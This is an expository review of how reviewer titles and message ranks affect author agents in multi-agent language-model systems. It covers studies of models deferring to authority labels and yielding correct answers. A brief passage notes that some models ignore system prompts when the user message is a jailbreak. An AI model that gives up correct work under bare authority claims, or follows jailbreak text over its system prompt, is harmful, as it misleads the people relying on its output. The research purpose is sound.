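# Role labels and reviewer authority in multi-agent prompts

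## Reviewer agents, author agents and role labels

A language model takes text and produces a continuation of it. A language-model agent wraps such a model in software that gives it a task, lets it act (run code, open a web page, edit a file), feeds the result back and calls the model again until the task is done. Each agent normally has a system prompt, which contains instructions that the developer writes in advance and the model receives before the task. System prompts often open by giving the model a role. For example, sample code on Cloudflare's developer site puts the line "You are an expert at safely removing code while ensuring no breaking changes" in one field and the details of the file in another.

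Builders also create teams of agents and give each agent a title. *Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) lists some examples. ChatDev and MetaGPT, which write software, have roles such as CTO, programmer and product manager. AutoGen, a general toolkit for agent teams, has a commander and a writer.

One of the simplest teams has two agents. Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024) describes a pattern for developers in which one model call generates a response and another evaluates it and returns feedback, in a loop. The author is the agent that produces the work and decides whether to change it, and the reviewer is the agent that comments on it.

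Builders add reviewers mainly because models are poor judges of their own output. InfoQ (2026), reporting on a system Anthropic built for long coding tasks, says agents often overrate their results, especially on subjective work such as design. Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineering lead at Anthropic, called separating the agent that does the work from the agent that judges it "a strong lever". The reviewer in that system opens the live web page, tests it and sends back detailed critiques on design quality, originality, craft and functionality. Anthropic took the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and a second tries to tell them from real ones. AWS, in *Workflow for evaluators and reflect-refine loops*, recommends a reflect-refine loop where a single pass is unreliable.

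Some evidence supports the worry about self-assessment. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the score that each of six models gave its own answers with the score that other models gave the same answers. Five scored themselves higher than the other models did, by about 1% for GPT-4-Turbo and 16% for Qwen2, while ChatGPT scored itself lower.

Anthropic names two signs that the loop suits a task: responses get demonstrably better with feedback, and the model can give meaningful feedback. The second may not hold, because the reviewer is also a language model and can be wrong.

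### An off-by-one error that is not there

Suppose an author agent has to write a function that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n. It correctly writes a Python loop over `range(1, n + 1)`. Python's `range` leaves out its upper end, so for n = 3 the loop adds 1, 2 and 3 and gets 6. A reviewer agent then wrongly reports an off-by-one error and says the author should use `range(1, n)`, which would return 3.

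The two versions of the story are word for word the same, except that the message to the author comes from "Agent 2" in one and "Senior Reviewer" in the other.

A reversal is a change of answer between the first pass and the second, such as when the author changes its code. Deference is moving towards another agent's position after seeing it, whether or not that position is right. Model output can vary between runs, so an experimenter has to repeat both versions many times over many tasks. If the author then reverses more often for "Senior Reviewer" than for "Agent 2", the difference between the two reversal rates is the label effect.

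### Four outcomes of a revision

In this example, the author starts with a correct answer and could be led to abandon it. Reviewers also catch real mistakes, and then the author should accept the correction. Every revision therefore falls into one of four categories.

| | Author keeps its answer | Author changes its answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First answer was right | right kept | right lost |
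| First answer was wrong | wrong kept | wrong fixed |

The grid fits yes/no questions exactly. With code or prose, an author can also replace one wrong answer with another. When measuring accuracy, this case counts as "wrong kept", even though the author reversed.

Suppose an author gets 90 of 100 tasks right, a reviewer objects to all 100 answers, and the author reverses ten of them. If the reversals fix eight wrong answers and break two right ones, the score rises to 96. If they fix one and break nine, it falls to 82. The reversal count is ten in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the review helped. The final score can also hide what happened during review, because an author that never reverses ends with 90, and so does one that fixes five wrong answers and breaks five right ones.

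Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, turn this into a formula for yes/no decisions. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *h* the rate at which the author changes its right answers, and *b* the rate at which it changes its wrong ones. Revision loses *ah* of the total and gains (1 − *a*)*b*, so accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*)*b* − *ah*,

which is positive only when *b*/*h* > *a*/(1 − *a*). An author that starts at 50% needs only to change wrong answers more often than right ones. At 80% it has to do so more than four times as often, and at 90% more than nine times. Selective revision, meaning that an author changes wrong answers much more often than right ones, is thus a stiffer requirement for a good author than for a bad one.

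A review can correct most of a model's errors and still lower its accuracy. In one of Tang and Lin's runs, GPT-4o-mini began with 91.8% of its answers right. It then received an objection and a short argument from a source that the prompt described as a specialist. It corrected 70.0% of its errors but gave up 27.7% of its right answers, and its accuracy fell by 19.7 points. The ratio *b*/*h* was about 2.5, and it needed to be above 11 to improve accuracy.

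That test is harsher than an ordinary review because the objecting source always takes the opposite side, whatever the model answered first. A competent reviewer objects mostly to wrong answers, so the author has fewer mistaken objections to sort out. How much this protects the author depends on how good the reviewer is, which the reviewer's title is supposed to indicate.

### Title, power and reasons

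Builders seldom give a reviewer a title and nothing else, so "the author gave way to the Senior Reviewer" can describe quite different events.

The author agent may have responded to the reviewer's title itself. Such a title gives an agent nominal authority, meaning standing that it has only because a prompt assigns it a name or description.

Or the workflow may have left the author agent little choice. If the software won't accept the function until the reviewer approves it or gives it a high enough score, the reviewer has structural authority. An author agent that rewrites a correct loop to get past such a check might do the same if the reviewer were labeled "Agent 2".

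Reasons give the author agent something to check. A bare "off-by-one error" only tells it where to look. If the reviewer instead reports that it ran the function with n = 3 and got the wrong total, or misquotes the Python documentation, the author can check the claim, but it can't tell from the code whether the reviewer is senior.

Anthropic's web-design evaluator combines detailed critiques, scoring criteria and a dedicated judging step in the workflow. When the author agent revises a page, we can't tell from the revision alone which of these caused the change, or whether the evaluator's role label contributed. A test of the label has to keep everything else the same, including the wording of the objection, which can change if the experimenter tells the reviewer model, as well as the author model, that the reviewer is senior.

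### Source credibility in people

The psychologists Hovland and Weiss (1951) ran this comparison on people in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*. They gave Yale students booklets of short articles on four current disputes, each ending with the name of an author or periodical. Different students saw the same article under different names. An article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine was attributed either to J. Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had rated trustworthy, or to *Pravda*, which 1% had rated trustworthy.

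Immediately afterwards, opinion had moved towards the article's position in a net 23.0% of cases under a trusted name and 6.6% under a distrusted one. The students had learned the same amount from both, about 3.3 out of four on a quiz of the facts, so the name seems to have affected only what they accepted. Four weeks later the difference in opinion had almost vanished. The sample was small (61 students who attended all three sessions, with four articles each), and the effect varied by topic. On submarines, the net change was 36% under the trusted name and zero under the distrusted one, while on the future of cinemas the distrusted gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune*.

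Hovland and Weiss noted that they had no neutral source, so they could not tell whether a trusted name makes a message more persuasive or a distrusted one makes it less so. The label "Agent 2" raises the same problem, because it may be neutral or may itself suggest low standing.

Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley drew this research together in *Communication and Persuasion* (1953), which divided a source's credibility into expertise and trustworthiness. According to *Persuasive Communication* (2022), in the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Psychology, scholarship on persuasion might not exist without that book. Tang and Lin trace their question back to it.

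Later psychologists asked when a message's source has more influence than its content. Chaiken (1980) contrasted detailed processing of a message with a heuristic view, in which people rely largely on simple rules, such as that experts are usually right. In a meta-analysis, *The Effects of Source Credibility*, Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel found that people's knowledge and motivation changed the influence of a credible source only when they had no prior attitude to the topic and could not form one from the message. If models worked the same way, a reviewer's title should have little influence on an author agent that already has an answer and can check it. This is a guess by analogy and needs testing on models.

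### Authority cues and single models

Early tests gave one model one question and a planted cue. *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023) presented models with opinions written as tweets, forum posts, public speeches and research papers. ChatGPT's opinions shifted further as the source became more authoritative, while Alpaca, a smaller open model, showed no significant effect.

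In *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) told a model that it held an inferior position and that the speaker held a superior one and was an expert in the field. After the model answered a two-option question, the speaker replied, "As an expert, I confirm that the answer should be B", and asked again. Half the questions had answers that every model knew, such as which country New York is in. The rest had answers nobody could know, such as the weather on a given day in 2027. The seven models varied a good deal between the two kinds of question, and most gave way to the expert more than to a crowd of simulated people. But Liu and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the title, because they did not compare the expert with an untitled speaker who makes the same correction. Taking an expert's word is also hardly an error when a question has no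 knowable answer.

Ye and colleagues tested fake references, as did Guiming Hardy Chen and others that year. A model acting as judge picked the better of two answers, then judged the pair again after another model had attached an invented citation to one of them. Across six judges, the verdict stayed the same in 66% to 87% of cases. When the judges repeated the task with nothing changed, they agreed with themselves 86% to 93% of the time, so some of the verdicts would probably have changed without the citation. The citation made a real difference for ChatGPT (66% against 91% in the control) but almost none for GPT-4-Turbo (85% against 86%). Like other reversal counts, this measure records whether a verdict changed but not whether the new one was better.

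The setup in *How Susceptible are LLMs to Influence in Prompts?* (Anagnostidis and Bulian, 2024) was closer to the author–reviewer case. One model argued for a particular answer, and a second model read the argument and then gave its own answer. The prompts assigned each model a level of expertise, from plain assistant up through five grades. The second model very often gave the answer the first had argued for, and higher stated authority made this slightly more frequent. Since the first model wrote its explanations in character, a higher grade may have changed the text as well as the label.

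Tests of this kind are still in use, and they still tend to vary several things at once. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) used a model to add invented citations and academic jargon to wrong answers and to rewrite the right ones in casual, hedged prose, so a judge that picks the wrong answer may be reacting to any of those changes. *The Silent Judge* (2025) is a cleaner test that puts plain labels on the answers. GPT-4o favoured answers marked "Expert" most, followed by "Human", "LLM" and "Unknown".

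### What multi-agent tests added

Choi and colleagues criticized such tests for inserting an artificial phrase and measuring only once. They had two agents discuss which of two texts was better over twelve turns, and gave one agent a title chosen from a psychological classification of types of power. In a second experiment, they kept the conversation fixed and changed only the speaker's role name. They attributed the influence they saw less to the ordinary agent yielding than to the titled agent holding its position. Their task deliberately has no right answer, so its outcomes can't be sorted into correct answers lost and wrong answers fixed. Tang and Lin's can, because they used questions with known answers and varied how the prompt described the source, but their models face only one objection before deciding.

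Most of the direct evidence involves either short questions with known answers or judgements of text quality. Long exchanges between an author and a reviewer over a piece of code, as in the running example, are much rarer.

The first question about that evidence is whether the title makes the author more deferential, so that it abandons `range(1, n + 1)` more often for "Senior Reviewer" than for "Agent 2" when the message is identical. The second is whether the title outweighs content, so that a senior reviewer with a bad objection moves the author more than an untitled reviewer with a good one.

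## How a reviewer's title reaches the author model

A reviewer's title can affect the author agent only if it appears in the text the author's model receives. Author and reviewer are usually separate model calls with separate prompts, so a builder may put "senior" in the reviewer's prompt but not in the author's. The author may then receive only unsigned objections, even if the architecture diagram shows a Senior Reviewer.

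Text about the reviewer's standing can reach the author model through the objection itself, the author's system prompt, the name on the message, the description of a tool the author uses to call the reviewer, or a rule about how the author must handle the objection.

### A title in the reviewer's own prompt

*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) prints its prompts in full, so readers can trace a title from one call to the next. In its coding team, a main agent writes the code, a reviewer comments on it, and a critic checks the reviewer's comments before the main agent edits the code. For tests on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, a Python script passes the text between the agents. The reviewer's prompt opens with "You are a senior software engineer reviewing a code artifact." The main agent's prompt for the revision contains the specification, its previous code, the review,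 and an instruction to rewrite the code "addressing the review". The word "senior" is not in that prompt, so if the main agent defers to the reviewer, the title can't have influenced it directly.

The title could still change the wording of the review, which might even begin with "As a senior engineer". The author model would then receive the title, but only as the reviewer's claim about itself. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) argues that models may discount such claims because any speaker can make them, and that a third-person attribution ("A Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is...") is closer to how authority works in the world. This is a conjecture about why an earlier experiment with self-described experts found that expertise changed the results by at most 4.4%. The earlier experiment also used descriptions of skill, while the later one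 used recognised job titles, so the first-person wording may not be the reason.

Qiu and Gill's prompts also contain a label besides "senior". In the author model's prompt, the review appears under the heading "Code review (consistent review from reviewer-critic loop)", which implies that the review has already passed a check. They used this template for every method that had a review, including the one with a single reviewer and no critic. The author model received this heading but never the "senior" label, so an experimenter who removed only "senior" would not change the label that the author model sees.

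The critic's prompt introduces the reviewer as "a fellow engineer". In one test on real code changes, the critic raised a concern that Qiu and Gill confirmed by hand was a real bug. The reviewer answered with an argument that cited no code, the critic gave in, and the final review left the bug out. Since the prompt gave the reviewer no higher rank, a confident reply may be enough to make one agent defer to another.

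### Titles that the author does receive

Qiu and Gill also tested their method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues. They replaced the script with a written protocol that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had to follow by itself. The main agent therefore received the whole protocol, including a line that describes the reviewer as "a senior software engineer" who evaluates qualities such as clarity, correctness and security. In the scripted experiment, the author model had not seen the reviewer's title.

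*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a document-writing system with seven agents that share a base prompt. A Composer drafts, a Corroborator checks the draft against the sources, and a Critic, who has no access to the sources, judges the argument. The Critic's own prompt describes it as a domain expert and experienced scholarly reviewer. The shared prompt defines the network of agents, so the Composer receives at least the name "Critic". The paper summarises the prompts without printing them, and its summary of the shared prompt names the agents but mentions no credentials.

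A description of the team can give the author model information about its reviewer or tell it whose judgment takes precedence. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) found a large difference between the two. Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano each rated the sentiment of a film review, saw the other's rating, and could then revise their own. In a pilot, Barkett told each copy its partner's credentials, such as a PhD and years of experience. The gap in deference between the high-status and low-status copies was 6 points, which could easily have been chance (p = 0.23). In the full experiment, Barkett called one copy "senior expert and team leader" and the other "junior trainee", and said whose judgment took precedence. The gap grew to 35 points. The junior copy moved towards its partner in 59% of trials, compared with 44% when the two had equal status.

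Barkett reads a PhD as a fact about the partner and "your partner's judgment should carry weight" as an order, which these models are trained to follow. This seems a fair reading, although the pilot and the full experiment differed in more than one phrase. The result does mean that the effect of a prompt containing "senior" may come from the words around it. The ratings had no stated right answer, so the extra deference was neither good nor bad.

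In a conversation among several agents, the reviewer's title may appear as the speaker name before the objection. Choi and colleagues varied this name in their second experiment. Builders can also choose names that carry no rank. In MARS, an existing method that Qiu and Gill compared with their own, three reviewers work independently, and a meta-reviewer receives their reviews under the headings "Reviewer 1", "Reviewer 2" and "Reviewer 3" and merges them.

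Job titles are a harder case. MetaGPT simulates a software company with architects and engineers, as Waites notes, and the CAMEL framework pairs an assistant agent with a user agent. These names are meant to divide the work. But human writing contains many examples of architects overruling engineers, so a model trained on it may learn a ranking that the builder didn't intend.

In coding agents, a reviewer's title can also reach the author model through a subagent, a separate agent that the main agent starts for a narrow task, as it would call any other tool. The main agent picks the type of subagent and writes the request, so the subagent's title is already in the main agent's context when the review comes back. Qiu and Gill's protocol allows the main agent to start the reviewer either as "general-purpose" or as "a code-reviewer agent type". A review written under the same instructions could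 therefore come back under a generic title in one run and a professional one in the next.

*COWRITER* (Amar, Lieber and colleagues, 2026) uses a reviewer in this on-demand way in a system that helps a person write long documents. A lead agent works through a list of steps, one of which is to get an "independent critique" from the Reviewer. The Reviewer reads the document and the stated writing goal but not the chat, and returns strengths, issues and suggested fixes. The lead agent then presents these to the human, who helps decide what to do. The Reviewer gives no score and has no veto, and the closest thing it has to a title is "independent".

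| System | Reviewer's title | What the author receives of it | After a negative review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qiu and Gill, on LiveCodeBench | senior software engineer | nothing, only the review | an instruction to rewrite the code "addressing the review" |
| Qiu and Gill, on SWE-bench Verified | senior software engineer | the full title, in the protocol | another edit and another review, up to a cap |
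| MARS, as Qiu and Gill ran it on SWE-bench Verified | meta-reviewer, "the decision authority" | the full title, in the protocol | the author must apply the suggestions |
| Waites | experienced scholarly reviewer | at least the name "Critic" | the draft goes back if it scores below about 85 |
| Amar and colleagues | reviewer | the name and the word "independent" | the lead agent shows the comments to the human |

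The last column matters at least as much as the middle two. In four of the five rows, the author model has been told or forced to do something about the review, so what it does is poor evidence of the title's effect.

### A score of 85

In Waites's system, the Corroborator first marks a draft substantiated or fabricated. If the draft passes, the Critic gives it a score from 0 to 100, meant as the chance that a reputable peer-reviewed journal would accept it. If the score is below the threshold, typically 85, the software returns the draft to the Composer with the Critic's comments. The Composer's prompt includes an instruction to embrace major revisions and not defend weak claims.

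Over 98 projects with complete review cycles, scores rose by a mean of 24.9 points between the first draft and the last, and projects took 4.3 rounds on average. These figures don't show that the author revised because the Critic was called an "experienced scholarly reviewer". The software sends back every draft below 85 whatever the Critic is called, so the number of revisions mostly reflects the threshold. The Critic also awarded the scores that rose. And a project that ends because its draft passed must end on a high score, so part of the rise is built into the procedure.

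One project shows that a single change of mind can have several possible causes. The user had asked for a summary of a literature review, but the source document was only a search transcript with titles, author names and snippets. The Corroborator rejected two drafts. The third draft was an honest list of the entries, and the Critic gave it 28. In the fourth, the Composer refused to invent themes missing from the source and offered four alternatives. That draft scored 85, and a reworked version scored 92. Before the fourth draft, the Composer had received a very low score, written comments on what was missing, and a standing instruction to accept major revisions. It may also have been told that the Critic was an expert. The change was probably for the better, but nothing in the record connects it to the Critic's credentials.

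Waites calls the results observations that motivate controlled experiments. The paper was drafted largely by the system it describes, under Waites's direction, and every run used Claude 4.5 models. Waites proposes comparing the system with a single agent that does everything and with a version in which only instructions limit access to sources, but neither experiment would remove the Critic's title.

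### A meta-reviewer with the last word

The MARS prompt that Qiu and Gill wrote for SWE-bench Verified gives the meta-reviewer both a title and power over the main agent, which is called the Author. The Author makes a fix, starts three reviewers in parallel, and then starts the meta-reviewer, which reads all three reviews. The prompt calls the meta-reviewer "the decision authority" and forbids the Author to combine the reviews by hand. If the meta-reviewer accepts the fix, the Author re-reads its work and may correct a subtle bug. If the meta-reviewer rejects it, the Author has to apply the suggestions to the existing fix without starting over. There are at most two rounds, and the process stops after the second revision.

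Suppose the Author has written the correct loop from the running example, and the meta-reviewer wrongly asks for `range(1, n)` in the second round. An Author that follows its prompt makes the change, and the process ends with the broken loop. A log of this run would show the Author replacing a correct answer at the meta-reviewer's request. The meta-reviewer's label, "decision authority", is partly a title and partly a description of the rule, and the rule would account for everything in the log without any effect from the title.

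An experimenter would need four versions of the prompt to test whether the title has an effect. The versions combine two names for the agent, "the meta-reviewer, the decision authority" or "Agent 5", with two rules for the Author, which must either apply the suggestions or consider them and decide for itself. The text of the suggestions stays the same. Under the strict rule, an obedient Author will probably comply nearly every time with either name, so the title will appear to have no effect even if it would have influenced an Author that had a choice. Comparing the original prompt with one that lacks both the title and the rule will show a large difference, but mostly because of the rule. Comparing the two versions in which the Author decides for itself isolates the title's effect.

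Qiu and Gill's own method has the same problem. Its protocol requires the main agent to edit until the reviewer approves on the first pass and the critic agrees at once. It also lists thoughts that should make the main agent stop and go through review, such as "I just wrote this, I know it's correct". The main agent has no step in which it can contest a review, so, as the author, it can hardly insist on its own version.

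In one SWE-bench task this went badly. The issue asked for one new argument to a function that writes tables. Claude Code, working without review, solved it with a 24-line patch. Under the review protocol, the reviewer asked during planning what would happen if a user called a related function separately, the critic let the question stand, and the main agent wrote extra code to handle it. The larger patch failed the hidden tests. The main agent had the reviewer's seniority in its prompt, but it also had a rule to address the review, the critic's assent, and a question that sounds quite reasonable. (Over all 500 tasks the protocol came out ahead, with 75.2% solved against 71.6% without review.)

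The two systems also enforce review differently. In Waites's system the software enforces the threshold, so the Composer can't release a draft that scored 80. On SWE-bench the rule to apply the meta-reviewer's suggestions is only text. The test harness collects whatever changes exist when the agent stops, so an Author that ignored the suggestions would still have its patch graded. An Author that reverses itself under this rule is therefore following instructions, and how reliably models do that depends partly on where the instructions appear in the input.

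### The rank of the message

A chat model receives its input as a series of messages, each marked with a type. The system message normally comes from the developer, user messages from whoever is using the product, and tool messages contain the results of the model's own actions. Developers intend these types to have different authority. OpenAI's 2024 *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave, has a rule that when developer and user conflict, "the developer message should take precedence". *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that ranks the system message highest, followed by user messages, the conversation history and tool outputs. It also notes that the GPT-5 system card describes a "chain of command" over sources of instructions.

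That order has no separate place for a fellow agent. A review must be sent as one of the existing message types, and which one depends on how the builder connects the agents. A reviewer in a chat may arrive as a user, with a user's standing. A subagent's review returns from a tool call, so it ranks lowest and is treated as information to consider, not an order. The reviewer's title and its objection can arrive at different ranks. In Qiu and Gill's SWE-bench runs, the task prompt describes the reviewer, while the reviews come back from subagents. A rule such as "apply the suggestions" then gives whatever the meta-reviewer writes the rank of the task prompt.

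All this matters for titles only if models respect the ranks, and Geng, Li and colleagues found that they often did not (*Control Illusion*, 2026, first released in 2025). They took 100 writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, and six pairs of demands that can't both be met, such as at least ten sentences and fewer than five. They put one demand in the system message and the other in the user message with the task, and used software to check which one the answer met. Given one demand alone, the six models met it 75% to 91% of the time. When the two conflicted, the models followed the system message in only 10% (Qwen-7B) to 46% (GPT-4o-mini) of cases on average. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message helped most models, but even GPT-4o reached only 64% on the simpler prompts.

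They then put both demands into one user message and attributed them to sources of different standing: a CEO and an intern, a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, a majority and a minority of experts. The score is the share of answers that met the higher-ranked demand, among answers that met exactly one.

| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
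| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that social standing, probably learned from human text, has a stronger influence than message type. The difference between the table's columns supports this, but the table is weaker evidence that titles themselves have a strong influence. Each demand had the higher-status label in half of the prompts, so a model that ignored the labels would score 50%. Against that baseline, the CEO label clearly swayed GPT-4o-mini and barely swayed Qwen-7B, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet sided with the intern more often than with the CEO. The scores in the first column are below 50% because the models favoured the user message, which also contained the task. Moving both demands into the same message would by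 itself push a score up towards 50%, which could account for most of Qwen-7B's jump from 14.4% to 54.0%.

Only the majority label beat its rival in all three models. This suggests that "the critic agrees" may be a stronger label for a reviewer than "senior". However, the tests used single-turn formatting demands with no right answer, such as a CEO asking for a reply in French, whereas a reviewer may be claiming that the author made a mistake.

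The 2025 version of the paper tests written rules more directly. Geng and colleagues labelled the demands "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and added a sentence on which to follow if they conflicted. Llama-70B's obedience to the favoured demand rose from 14% to 76% when the sentence was in the system message, and to 80% when it was in the user message. In all six models, the labels and rule raised obedience well above the level reached by using the system message's position alone. If this carries over to review, a plain sentence about whose view prevails will influence the author model more than which message the review arrives in, which fits Barkett's contrast between credentials and orders.

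Later attempts to restore the intended ranking have had mixed success. Zeng and colleagues edit the model's internal state while it reads the prompt. They find the parts of the network where lower-ranked text influences the first word of the answer more than higher-ranked text does, then strengthen the stored signal from the higher-ranked text and weaken the other. On Geng and colleagues' tests, this raised obedience to the system message from under 18% to as much as 92%. Zeng and colleagues also used the method to counter social standing, weakening the CEO's demand and strengthening the intern's. This cut the rate at which models followed the higher-status demand from 31–61% to 8–23%. Someone still has to mark which text should take priority, so the method can enforce a ranking but can't distinguish good objections from bad ones.

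*Who is In Charge?*, a follow-up to *Control Illusion*, tested a cruder form of steering, adding a fixed direction to the model's activations. This boosted whichever instruction the model already seemed to prefer, whether it came from the system or the user, and even random directions increased compliance. Training appears to work better. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2026), reinforcement learning that taught models to reason about the ranks of instructions improved results by about 20 points when instructions conflicted.

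Newer models also differ greatly in how closely they follow the system prompt. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) covers eight open models and several styles of system and user message. Gemma-4-31B followed the system prompt in every combination, while two Llama models almost never did when the user message was a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's rules. Writing the system prompt in an authoritative style raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance with it by 27 points but had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B. Giving a reviewer a grand title in the author model's system prompt may therefore affect each model differently.

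## The same objection with and without an expert label

Tang and Lin's experiment, published in November 2026, comes close to comparing "Agent 2" with "Senior Reviewer". In it, a source contradicts a model's answer in the same words each time, and the only planned change is a sentence about the source's expertise.

Their models answered 1,989 yes/no questions, each with an excerpt that should be enough to answer it. PubMedQA supplied 890 biomedical questions about research abstracts. SciFact supplied 299, in which the model decides whether an abstract supports a scientific claim, and ContractNLI supplied 800, in which it decides whether a contract supports a statement about it. Tang and Lin left out questions whose official answer was "maybe" or "neutral", so each remaining question has a right answer. That answer is "yes" for about 69% of them.

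### One first answer, three second passes

Each model first answered the question from the excerpt. Tang and Lin stored that answer and ran three separate second passes from it. All three repeated the question and the excerpt and asked the model to reconsider using only the excerpt. They differed in what came with the request:

- Neutral reflection: nothing more.
- Anonymous disagreement: "I asked another assistant the same question. They answered:" and then the opposite of the model's first answer.
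- Expert disagreement: the same text with an extra sentence in the middle, "This assistant is specialized in", followed by the field.

The source gives no reasons, so a model that changes its answer does so without new information about the excerpt. Reusing the first answer across conditions also removes some noise. With separate first passes, one condition might start with more wrong answers than another, and the reversal rates could differ for that reason alone.

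The prompts also differ slightly in how much filler they contain. Tang and Lin padded them to similar lengths with sentences such as "Take a moment to consider the excerpt before responding", so the gap between the expert and the anonymous source in this main audit could partly reflect the filler. A later test, described below, has no filler.

Five models took the full audit: GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two smaller open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

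### Drift, disagreement and the label

Let *r*₀ be the share of questions on which a model reverses after neutral reflection, *r*₁ the share after anonymous disagreement, and *r*₃ the share after expert disagreement. (The gap in the numbering is Tang and Lin's, who used 2 for a control.) They define three quantities:

- drift, *D* = *r*₀
- disagreement sensitivity, *G* = *r*₁ − *r*₀
- the label effect, *P* = *r*₃ − *r*₁

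The three add up to *r*₃, so they divide the reversals after expert disagreement into those that would happen without disagreement, those that any disagreement adds, and those that the expert label adds.

| Model | Neutral reflection (*D*) | Anonymous | Expert | Disagreement sensitivity (*G*) | Label effect (*P*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.4% | 11.5% | 18.4% | +8.1 | +6.9 |
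| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.6% | 21.1% | 23.7% | +15.5 | +2.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.5% | 13.4% | 11.5% | +7.9 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.1% | 18.1% | 23.4% | +5.0 | +5.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.4% | 13.0% | 18.0% | +8.6 | +5.0 |

Four of the five models reversed their answers more often when the objection was attributed to an expert. However, in every model except Llama, an anonymous assistant's disagreement added more reversals than the expert label did. Llama changed 23% of its answers after an expert's objection, but it also changed 13% when nobody disagreed. An experimenter who compared only its answers before and after the objection would have attributed all 23% to the expert.

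The label effect is the difference between two counts. GPT-4o-mini reversed its answer on 154 questions only when the source was labeled an expert, and on 17 only when the source was anonymous. For Llama the counts were 247 and 143. The models sampled their answers with some randomness, so part of each count is probably chance, and only the difference between them is evidence about the label.

Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the opposite pattern, with 56 questions against 93. The label lowered its reversals by 4.1 points when the model had first answered "yes" and raised them by 2.8 points when it had first answered "no". Tang and Lin suggest that mentioning a specialist might prompt the model to re-read the excerpt, but they did not test this.

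Claude Sonnet 4's positive label effect comes entirely from the contracts. On medicine and science alone, it reversed 2.5 points less often for the expert than for the anonymous source. Some of the contract excerpts lack a passage they should contain, but leaving out those 48 questions changes almost nothing. A model's label effect can therefore depend on the field, even with the same wording.

The results seem stable over time. Tang and Lin repeated the GPT-4o-mini test on 224 medical questions six months later, and the model's reversal rate after expert disagreement was 24.1%, compared with 25.9% in the first test.

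For the two open models, the study also measured how strongly the model favoured "Yes" over "No", using the logarithm of the ratio between the scores it gave the two words. Llama's log ratio moved towards the source's answer by an average of 0.17 after neutral reflection, 1.15 after anonymous disagreement and 1.68 after expert disagreement. Mistral's moved by 0.21, 3.59 and 5.40. So the expert label shifts the log ratio further even on questions where the answer stays the same. In 63% of Llama's reversals after expert disagreement, and 27% of Mistral's, the log ratio still favoured the first answer. In these cases, the objection had made the first answer less likely, and the random draw then produced the other one.

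### What the extra reversals did to accuracy

The formula for the change in accuracy, (1 − *a*)*b* − *ah*, applies to the expert pass and to the anonymous pass. (As before, *a* is initial accuracy, and *h* and *b* are the rates at which a model changes right and wrong answers.) Subtracting one pass from the other gives the label's own effect on accuracy:

(1 − *a*)(*b*₃ − *b*₁) − *a*(*h*₃ − *h*₁).

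GPT-4o-mini got 87.0% of its first answers right. The expert label raised the rate at which it changed wrong answers from 21.6% to 28.2%, and the rate at which it changed right answers from 10.0% to 16.9%. The two increases are nearly equal (6.6 and 6.9 points), but the first applies to 13% of the questions and the second to 87%, so the label gained about 0.9 points of accuracy and lost about 6.0, a net loss of 5.1 points. Tang and Lin's paired estimate, which uses unrounded data, is 5.2.

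By the same formula, a label can cause more reversals without reducing accuracy. With Claude Sonnet 4, the label raised the reversal rate by 10 points for wrong answers but only 1.3 points for right ones. The two effects nearly cancelled out, and accuracy changed by +0.3 points (95% interval −1.0 to +1.6).

Tang and Lin's published rates are also enough to split the total accuracy change into the parts due to asking again, disagreement and the label. The first two columns below are calculated from these rates and may be off by about a tenth of a point.

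| Model | Asked to reconsider | Anonymous disagreement added | Expert label added | Total change after expert disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.2 | −11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.1 | −12.3 | +0.3 | −16.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −3.6 | −5.6 | +2.4 | −6.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.2 | +1.2 | −3.8 | −2.3 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.3 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −1.9 |

All five models became less accurate, but the expert label affected them differently. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell the most, and the label did not contribute to the drop. The label accounted for almost half of GPT-4o-mini's 11-point drop. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the label reversed part of the drop caused by disagreement.

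Llama differs from the other models in that an anonymous objection made it slightly more accurate, while the same objection with an expert label made it less accurate than it was initially. At 83.0% initial accuracy, a model has to change its wrong answers 4.9 times as often as its right ones to keep the same accuracy. Llama's ratio was 5.7 with the anonymous source and 4.0 with the expert. The label raised the reversal rate by nearly the same amount in Llama (5.2 points) and Mistral (5.0 points), but Mistral's extra reversals fixed more mistakes, and its accuracy loss from the label is small enough to be chance.

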